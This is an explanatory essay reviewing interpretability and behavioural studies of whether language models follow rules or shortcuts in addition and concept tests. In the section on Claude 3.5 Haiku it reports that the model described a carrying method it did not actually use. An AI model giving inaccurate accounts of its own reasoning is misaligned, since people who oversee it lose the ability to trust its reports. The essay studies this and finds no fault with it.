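A model could follow a rule on one task and rely on shortcuts in another, or even use both to answer a single question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models normally work this way. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter the insides of trained networks to find out what the networks compute. They recommend asking which mechanisms produce a given model's answers on a given task, because they think it is unhelpful to ask whether language models in general understand things.

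### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in seeing connections, an idea they trace to Wittgenstein, among others. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

The lowest tier is concepts. A model has something like a concept if a single internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing and influences what the model writes. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The next tier is facts about the world, which connect features, as in "Marie Curie was a physicist". Some of these facts change as a text goes on, such as the position of the pieces in a game.

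The top tier is principles. A model reaches it when it stops relying on a store of separate facts and instead computes them with one compact circuit, a group of components that together perform a particular calculation. Similarly, a child who has memorized fifty sums as separate facts can, after learning the principle of addition, work out those fifty and any others.

A model that reaches the higher tiers keeps its cruder methods. It may still reproduce passages from its training text, continue common phrases and rely on correlates. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a large network has room for many mechanisms and that little in its training limits it to one per task. They compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

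In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe such a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went from the city to the state and then to its capital. But the model also had a shortcut to the answer that ran alongside these two steps.

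When a model has both a rule and a shortcut, the shortcut sometimes determines its answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the content is plausible, can override it. The model readily accepts the argument that all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, and therefore all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept the equally valid argument that all apples are "vegetations", all vegetations are institutions, and therefore some apples are institutions. Millière and Buckner would describe this as a gap between competence and performance, in which a system has an ability but fails to show it because something else interferes.

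Addition is a good test of the view because everyone agrees on the rule and several groups have looked for it inside networks.

### Adding on a clock

Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do this kind of addition modulo 113, giving it examples but never telling it the rule.

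When they took the trained network apart, they found that it treats numbers as angles, much as a clock does with hours. It gives every candidate answer c a score built from terms of this form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and p is the size of the loop. The whole number k is how many times the angle goes round the circle while a number goes once round the loop. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of p, so the cosine is 1, its maximum.

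On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer to 7 + 8 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 both score 0.87. A network whose calculations are slightly imprecise could easily pick one of them. Adding a second term with k = 5 separates them:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
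| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2 |

The answer 3 now scores 2 and the answer 4 scores 0. The next highest answers, 1 and 5, score one point less than 3. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To get these scores, the network has to combine the two angles by multiplying and adding, which it can do with a formula from school trigonometry:

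cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On the clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The formula gives (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0, and the matching formula for the sine gives 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, where the 3 is.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Without the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept only those frequencies in its output, its average penalty fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

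### A network that memorised first

The network didn't start out with this method. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the other problems stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

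The change was gradual inside the network, though it looks sudden from outside. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies at different points in training to see how much the network depended on them. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised answers. Between then and pass 9,400, it built the calculation with angles and came to rely on it even for problems it had already memorised. Its accuracy on new problems rose only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, as it lost the memorised answers.

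A training technique called weight decay drove the change by continually pushing the network's weights towards zero. This pressure favours one calculation that solves every problem over thousands of separately stored answers. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. They showed no delay when they had enough training data from the start.

So for several thousand passes, one network contained both memorised answers and a general rule. This is the clearest case of the mixture that Beckmann and Queloz describe, although here the rule eventually replaced the memorised answers. They think the finished circuit understands a principle, because it uses one method for all the sums and answers new ones correctly.

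If so, the understanding is very narrow. The network has one input symbol for each number from 0 to 112, so it has no symbol for 113, which addition modulo 114 requires. A person who understood modular addition could move from the hours of the clock to the days of the week without working through thousands of new examples. The network has learned a rule for addition modulo 113, but it lacks the more general idea that the modulus can change.

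### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn ordinary addition from the sums in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 do arithmetic. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and analysed only those that the model got right.

The researchers first located the components that affect the answer by swapping in activations from a different problem and seeing whether the answer changed. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters kept 96% of its performance when they replaced the activity of all other components with averages. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, largely determined the answer.

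Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron was active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. Each slightly raised the score of the right answer, 158, and together they made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a real algorithm and plain memorisation.

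They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one of their patterns. That figure depends on which patterns they looked for and how loose a match they accepted (an overlap of more than 60%). Disabling neurons gave stronger evidence. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

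The researchers also found that the model's heuristic neurons gave the right answer less support in total on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right. A shortage of heuristics doesn't explain these failures, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more heuristic neurons.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the heuristics as they developed. The neurons accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method or that a general rule later replaced them. But the earliest copy they examined could already do arithmetic fairly well, so they could have missed an earlier change.

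### Numbers on several circles

A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) re-examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that these models add with a version of the clock method. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

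In these models, the activations for a number place it on several circles at once, as well as along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, or corkscrew, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that name for the whole arrangement. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
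|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle of 10 gives the last digit of the sum but doesn't distinguish 95 from 85. The circle of 100 does distinguish them, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so it gives the size of the sum roughly. Together, the two circles provide both the approximate size and the exact last digit.

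To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the activations for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the part of the activations that their helix describes raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a fitted curve without circles. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

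The researchers also found that GPT-J's middle layers combine the two numbers to form the position of the sum, and its later layers turn that position into an answer. They couldn't find the exact step that turns the two positions into one, but they suspect that the model uses the trigonometric formulas. They also say that the clock method may be only one of several the models use, especially in Llama, where the position of the sum had less influence on the answer.

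The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms. Its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so in Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms it reads a position on a circle. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) falls between the two accounts. It found that models use slowly repeating patterns to approximate the size of a sum and quickly repeating ones to determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

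Researchers still disagree about how organised the process is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of unrelated patterns, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a procedure with stages. The evidence for the stages is fairly good in GPT-J, but it is missing one step, so it doesn't establish that the model follows the whole procedure.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum, 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from features that are easier to interpret, and followed how these features affect one another. They found that the model used two paths in parallel.

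One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found no sign of it inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. However, the model had given its answer in one word before anyone asked for an explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer.

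The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 had to end about 39 minutes later. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a model can work out that volume 36 belongs to 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

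That reference contained no plus sign, so the model had to recognize that the volume number and the journal's age determine the year, and then apply the same arithmetic as in 36 + 59. If having a concept means being able to use it in unfamiliar cases, this comes much closer to having one than a high score on a page of sums would.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. Their published examples, which are successes, are good evidence that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not of how common they are. Newer models may add numbers differently.

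### When heuristics amount to a rule

Some arithmetic heuristics are always true but give only part of the answer. For example, two whole numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a sum ending in 5. The word "heuristic" can mislead here because it suggests a shortcut that relies on a correlate and only usually works, such as answering "yes" to a logic problem because it contains many rules.

Of the two paths, the one that estimates the sum's size can go wrong. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the model always gets the right answer, because only one number that close has the right last digit. Suppose the true sum is 95. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, since 85 is further from 92. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, and the model would be wrong by ten. Wherever its estimates are close enough, a model with these two heuristics gives the same answers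 as the rule for addition.

It also doesn't matter much that several parts contribute to the answer. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, no single frequency clearly separated the right answer from the wrong ones, and the network got its answer by adding five frequencies together. If that network has a rule, then a calculation can be a rule even when none of its parts would be enough alone.

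Shortcuts and the school method differ in how they handle longer numbers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with numbers in the millions, so a model that relied on such neurons would need new ones for every new range. The school method applies the same step to each column, however many columns there are. The studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama couldn't test this, because they used only numbers that fit into a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2, which reads each digit as a separate token, must also have some way to combine the digits.

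### Whether people add differently

People also use a mixture of methods. Most adults know from memory that 6 + 9 is 15, and many would notice that 36 + 59 must be a bit less than 100. An adult who sees the answer at a glance might still describe carrying the 1 if a child asked how to add the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the models' circles to decimal digits, which also repeat every 10, 100 and so on.

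Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on heuristics, but they think that people, unlike models, can notice and override them, and that people look for a few principles that explain many things. Someone who wrote 85 for 36 + 59 could compare it with a rough estimate, see that it was too low and realize they had forgotten to carry the 1. In the models they discuss, different mechanisms mostly add their contributions together, with little to check one against another. They conclude that people should trust a model less than a person who performs equally well, because the model's good answers may come from a principle or from a collection of shallow tricks.

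Comparing models with people this way isn't entirely fair to the models. The studies of addition required an immediate answer, which is more like asking a person to add in their head than with pencil and paper. A reasoning model can write down the digits, carry the 1 and check the result. Its written steps may not always determine its answer, but they let it correct a bad first guess, which it can't do in a single pass through the network. People also make many mistakes they never notice. The difference in arithmetic looks more like one of degree, and its size depends on how much a model can write before answering.

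### Whether "both" could turn out to be wrong

The view that one model uses both rules and shortcuts is testable only if it specifies when each should determine the model's answer. Otherwise, any mixture of right and wrong answers would fit it.

To explain grokking, Varma and others proposed in 2023 that a memorising circuit and a general one compete under weight decay, which penalises large weights. The penalty for memorising grows with every additional example, while the penalty for the general circuit stays about the same. Suppose that storing one answer adds 1 unit of penalty and the general circuit adds 1,000. With 3,000 training examples the general circuit has the lower penalty, but with 300 examples memorising does. A network that has already learned the rule should therefore lose it again if researchers continue its training on only 300 examples. Near the point where the penalties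 are equal, a network might generalise only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that experiments confirmed both predicted effects, called ungrokking and semi-grokking. If a network had only one way of answering, there would be no reason to expect it to unlearn a rule just because it saw fewer examples.

An experiment also supports the idea that larger models contain separate mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Merullo and others, who looked for weights that matter a little to many inputs and weights that matter only to a few. Removing the second kind made models much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared their logical reasoning. Equal damage to recitation and reasoning would have made it hard to argue that they depend on different parts of the model.

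The same result doesn't quite fit the three tiers. Beckmann and Queloz count knowing facts as a kind of understanding, but here the ability to recall facts disappeared along with the ability to recite. That may be unavoidable, since no one can work out from a principle that Marie Curie was a physicist, and a model has to store the fact somehow. The fact would differ from a memorised sentence if the model could use it in other contexts, as it used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

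The view predicts that if a model adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, many of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, in either direction. Someone using the school method can also be off by ten after forgetting to carry, but only in sums that involve carrying. Since 31 + 64 needs no carrying, an answer of 85 or 105 would point to a bad estimate. Beckmann and Queloz make no prediction this specific about syllogisms. They can explain after a mistake that the circuit for logical form was outweighed, but they can't yet predict which arguments will cause this.

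## Tests that separate a concept from its usual correlates

Researchers can't look inside most commercial models, but they can choose what to ask them. As in Pfungst's tests of Hans, the useful questions are those that a model that had learned the concept would answer differently from one that had learned only its correlates.

### Building the questions

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model has the concept of a grandmother. The examiner starts by stating the concept, which is a woman whose child has a child, and then lists features that usually accompany it, such as old age and white hair. The next step is to write a short story in which the concept and the correlates agree, and to edit it:

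| Version | Story | Is Rosa a grandmother? | What her age and hair suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rosa is 71 and has white hair. She bakes for her daughter's children. | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict | Rosa is 39 and has black hair. She bakes for her daughter's children. | Yes | No |
| Control | Rosa is 74 and has grey hair. She bakes for her daughter's children. | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse conflict | Rosa is 71 and has white hair. She has no children and bakes for her neighbour's. | No | Yes |

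The control version changes as many words as the conflict version, but Rosa still looks like a typical grandmother. If the model fails on the control version too, her age is probably not the reason it fails. The reverse conflict catches a model that answers "yes" every time.

The stories should be new, because a model's training data may include published ones and their answers. Researchers should also give the stories to people. If many people also answer that a 39-year-old can't be a grandmother, the model's mistake is weak evidence that it lacks a concept people have.

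Examiners can also hide everything except the correlate and measure how often a model still answers correctly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which models answered legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. GPT-5.6 picked the right option 52.4% of the time, on 400 items that had already passed a screen for questions answerable this way. DeepSeek R1 got 23.1%, about what guessing would achieve. A good score on the full questions would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-5.6 had applied the law.

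The method is older than today's models. Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, are pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "big". Changing that word changes what "it" refers to, from the trophy to the suitcase. Language models had mostly mastered the original collection by about 2020.

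GSM-Symbolic later changed the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems and reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Adjusting for this removed about half of the remaining effects.

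### What 200 pairs can show

Suppose a model answers 200 stories like Rosa's, each in its original and its conflict version, with these invented results:

| | Conflict version right | Conflict version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 164 | 20 | 184 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. To find out whether this could be luck, the examiner can ignore the 176 pairs in which the model got both versions right or both wrong, since they don't favour either version. In the other 24, the model got only the original right 20 times and only the conflict version right four times. If the edit made no difference, each of these 24 would be like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4, in either direction, is

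p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0015

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 24 tosses can give zero, one, two, three or four heads. This paired comparison is McNemar's test. If the examiner overlooked the pairing and compared 184 out of 200 with 168 out of 200, the probability would be about 0.014, so the same data would look like weaker evidence.

The edit clearly made the model less accurate, but a model that judged only by age and hair would have got all 200 conflict versions wrong, and this one got 168 right. This suggests that it usually goes by the family relationship, but that age sometimes overrides it.

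That reading could change once the examiner looks at the control versions. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Control edits harmless | Control edits equally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Originals right | 184 | 184 |
| Control versions right | 183 | 168 |
| Conflict versions right | 168 | 168 |
| Only the control right, against only the conflict right | 19 to 4 | 12 to 12 |
| Probability of a split this uneven by luck | 0.003 | 1 |

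In the left-hand column, the model does well when Rosa's age is changed to 74 but struggles when it is changed to 39, so her age affects its performance. In the right-hand column, every edit reduces performance equally. The model may have memorised the originals, or small changes of wording may cause it to make mistakes. That is a weakness, but it is not evidence that the model confuses grandmothers with old women.

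The examiner should compare the conflict versions directly with the controls, as the table does. Comparing each only with the originals can mislead, because one drop may be statistically significant and the other not, even when they are nearly the same size.

### True in principle or merely common

Some correlates are facts about the world, so an examiner can't remove them from a test. People treat wings as part of what it is to be an airplane, but passengers as something airplanes often have. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada calls these principled and statistical properties. Principled properties tend to be more common, so a model that has only learned how common each property is could appear to know the difference.

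Prasada and others have argued that people can't learn this distinction from associations, partly because the two kinds of sentence have the same form. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, tested whether language models could learn it from text.

Eighty-four American English speakers rated 208 statements about objects, people and animals. Some ratings were for truth, from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" averaged 2.6. For passengers, adding the same phrase lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6. People also rated prevalence, which is how likely an airplane is to have the property, and how strongly the property suggests that an unknown thing is an airplane.

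Hu and colleagues then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant, to test whether the "because" ratings still helped to identify the principled properties once prevalence was known. For example, nearly all cars have engines and nearly all have radios. Someone who rates both statements equally true "because they are cars" is probably going by prevalence, while someone who rates engines much higher must be using something else. People's ratings remained almost as informative after the researchers controlled for prevalence.

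Six models from around 2018 and 2019, including BERT and GPT-2, did badly. They weren't built to answer such questions, so Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between each model's vectors for pairs such as "airplanes" and "have wings". In all six models, similarity was higher on average for principled properties, but the difference largely disappeared after controlling for prevalence.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rate the statements on the same scale as the people, so Hu and colleagues asked for each rating 15 times and averaged the answers. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05), while GPT-4's separated them clearly (t = 5.18). The t-value is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty, and researchers usually want it to be at least about 2. The two models' judgments of individual items also correlated more strongly with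 people's (0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4) than the older models' did (0.21 to 0.28).

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now old, so the failures here come from systems that hardly anyone still uses. GPT-4's success is also evidence against the claim that a system could never acquire the distinction by association. Hu and colleagues think people probably acquire it differently, but suggest that language may contribute more to people's basic concepts than psychologists had assumed.

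The improvement from BERT to GPT-4 may partly come from the change in how researchers tested the models. They tested the older models with similarity scores, which can't include the words "because they are airplanes", so those models never got the question that most sharply separates the two kinds of property. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doesn't have this problem. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback and hasn't published its training data, so nobody can say how much of the ability came from predicting text.

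GPT-4 could also have used a correlate other than prevalence. Wings may appear in explanations more often than passengers do, in sentences such as "planes can fly because they have wings", and GPT-4 could have learned that pattern. A supporter of the conceptual-role view would reply that knowing what a property explains is a large part of knowing that it is principled.

Invented categories would make a better test. A researcher could tell a model that drebbins are machines for drying boots, that every drebbin has a heating coil, and that every drebbin so far has been green. Both properties are then equally common, and nobody has written anything about drebbins. A model that separates the concept from its correlates should accept that drebbins have heating coils because they are drebbins, but doubt that they are green because they are drebbins.

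### Taking the right answer off the list

In a multiple-choice test, a model may pick the right option because it has often seen that option's words near the question's. To break this link, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right option. They did this to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public collection covering 57 subjects, and 950 questions from unpublished university entrance tests. These are some of the results on MMLU in English:

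| Model | Original questions right | Edited questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |

The 2026 journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, reports that 16 models lost between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy. Models trained for reasoning lost much less than most others, and size was a poor predictor of how much a model lost. The first version had treated differences between public and private questions, and between original and translated ones, as signs that the models had memorised answers. The journal version reports only partial effects of earlier exposure and minimal differences between languages.

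GPT-3.5 scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct in real tests. If so, the edit removes one correlate but introduces another that favors the wrong answers, and the drop in accuracy combines the two effects.

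Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a similar test on 28 models. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right option. It hardly changed when the phrase replaced a wrong option as a control, so the phrase's presence alone doesn't explain the drop. But the control can't rule out a tendency to avoid choosing the phrase, because avoiding it doesn't lower accuracy when it is a wrong answer.

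Another of their experiments suggests that the habit matters. They further trained a small Llama 3 model on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong one. The model seems to have become more likely to choose the phrase, whether or not it also got better at checking the other options.

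Students have trouble with this option too. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which making it the right answer lowered the average score from 0.614 to 0.418, a relative drop of 32%. For o3-mini on MMLU, the relative drop was 27%. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but few teachers would conclude from such a drop that their students had only memorised the course.

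Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same edit to medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed for 68 of them that no other option was correct. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's correct answers fell from 63 to 57, o3-mini's from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 55 to 29. They found every drop significant using McNemar's test, but the evidence for DeepSeek-R1's drop is weak. Even if it lost six questions and gained none, the exact version of the test would give a p-value of 0.03, and if it lost seven and gained one, the p-value would be 0.07.

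Newer models still make this mistake, though how often depends heavily on the questions and instructions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions and let models abstain. Models lost a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. To exclude questions that a model couldn't do, Kim and Jung looked at those it had answered correctly in every run of the original test. Even when explicitly told to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and Gemini 3 Flash on 9.1%.

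When the instructions mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time. It had been able to solve these problems, and a sentence of advice removed most of the errors. This suggests that the model usually answers as if one of the options must be right, as people taking an exam would. Kim and Jung also tried penalties of half a point and two points, which made little difference.

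The problem looks worse outside mathematics. In a smaller set of questions covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably answered, although the right answers there are less clear-cut. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a similar range for GPT-6 Luna, a later OpenAI model. Luna chose "none of the above" at least 93% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were the question's own wrong options, it did so 79% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 17% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Some of the errors on legal cases may be reasonable disagreements, since a wrong option there may be arguable.

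### Edits that should change the answer

If rewording a question lowers a model's score, wording has some effect on its answers. The meaning of the question could still have a much larger effect. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, therefore compared two kinds of edit, using only questions that the model had already answered correctly. A deep edit changes what the question means, and a surface edit changes only how it looks. If the question is "What is 50 times 20?", hiding the 50 leaves it without an answer, while hiding the word "is" leaves the answer at 1,000. Their main measure is

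score = (share of answers that change after deep edits) − (share that change after surface edits)

A model that responded only to meaning would score 1, and one whose answers changed equally often after both kinds of edit would score 0.

In a first trial, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters still answered 89% of the questions correctly after surface edits, but gave the original answer to only 6% after deep edits, for a score of 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 81% and 53%, for a score of 0.47 − 0.19 = 0.28. The smaller model often kept giving the original answer after a deep edit had left the question without an answer.

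Han and colleagues then tested 12 models on five tasks, including multiplication, word problems and common-sense questions. Most of the scores were positive, and more accurate models tended to have higher scores. The commercial GPT and Claude models relied more on deep structure, while the open models were more sensitive to surface changes, though the larger open models were less so. The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

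They also used the score to detect a shortcut they had deliberately created. They trained Llama 3 models to recognise toxic comments, using data in which comments that mentioned a group of people were usually toxic. As they made this correlation stronger, the score fell but accuracy stayed high on comments that fitted the pattern, so an accuracy test on those comments would not have detected the change.

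However, the score counts any change of answer, even if the new answer is wrong. A model that had only memorised a table of products would score perfectly in the multiplication example, because hiding the 50 changes what it looks up and hiding "is" doesn't. The results are good evidence that these models respond to more than a question's format, but not that they follow a general rule.

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. For each problem a model got wrong, they found one with similar grammar that it had solved, and had a language model rewrite the failed problem in the style of the solved one. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, rewriting raised Llama's accuracy from 75.4% to 83.3%, Mistral's from 48.3% to 59.7%, and Qwen's from 84.5% to 88.9%. The researchers conclude that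 many errors come from unfamiliar sentence structure, and that the models could do the mathematics.

These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers reworded only the failed problems, so accuracy could only go up. Someone who retested only the 16 failures in the grandmother example would find four successes and report a rise from 184 to 188, even though the same edit turned 20 right answers into wrong ones. To measure the effect of rewording, the researchers needed to also reword the problems the models had solved. Retesting the failed problems unchanged would have shown how many of the gains came from a second try.

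A separate comparison of the original problems provides better evidence. The GSM8K problems that each model got wrong had more complex grammar on average than the ones it got right, by a measure based on how much a reader has to keep in mind. But longer and more complicated stories may also require more complicated mathematics.

The strongest recent models seem to have less trouble with changes in wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of edit, from mild to severe, to the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. The stronger models mostly coped with changes of format and phrasing. They did much worse when an edit made the problem impossible, because they tended to answer anyway. Kim and Jung found similar errors after removing the right option.

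### Right answers from unintended rules

An examiner can also ask a model to state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual analogies built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, worries that models may give right answers for the wrong reasons.

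In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the highest and lowest objects. People saw the grids as pictures, but the models received them as rows of numbers, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule worked on all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule.

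The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. The table gives the results for models that received text and could run Python code:

| Solver | Grids right | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
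| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 did slightly better than people when judged by its grids alone, but judging by its rules as well, it was more likely than people to have reached a right answer in a way that might not work elsewhere.

Part of the gap may come from the format. People saw only pictures, so they couldn't have sorted anything by colour code, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has given people the number grids. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, though in the cases they checked, the stated rule matched the grid more than 90% of the time.

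When the models received pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of a grid, so they sometimes found the right rule and still drew the wrong answer. A test that scores only answers can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it.

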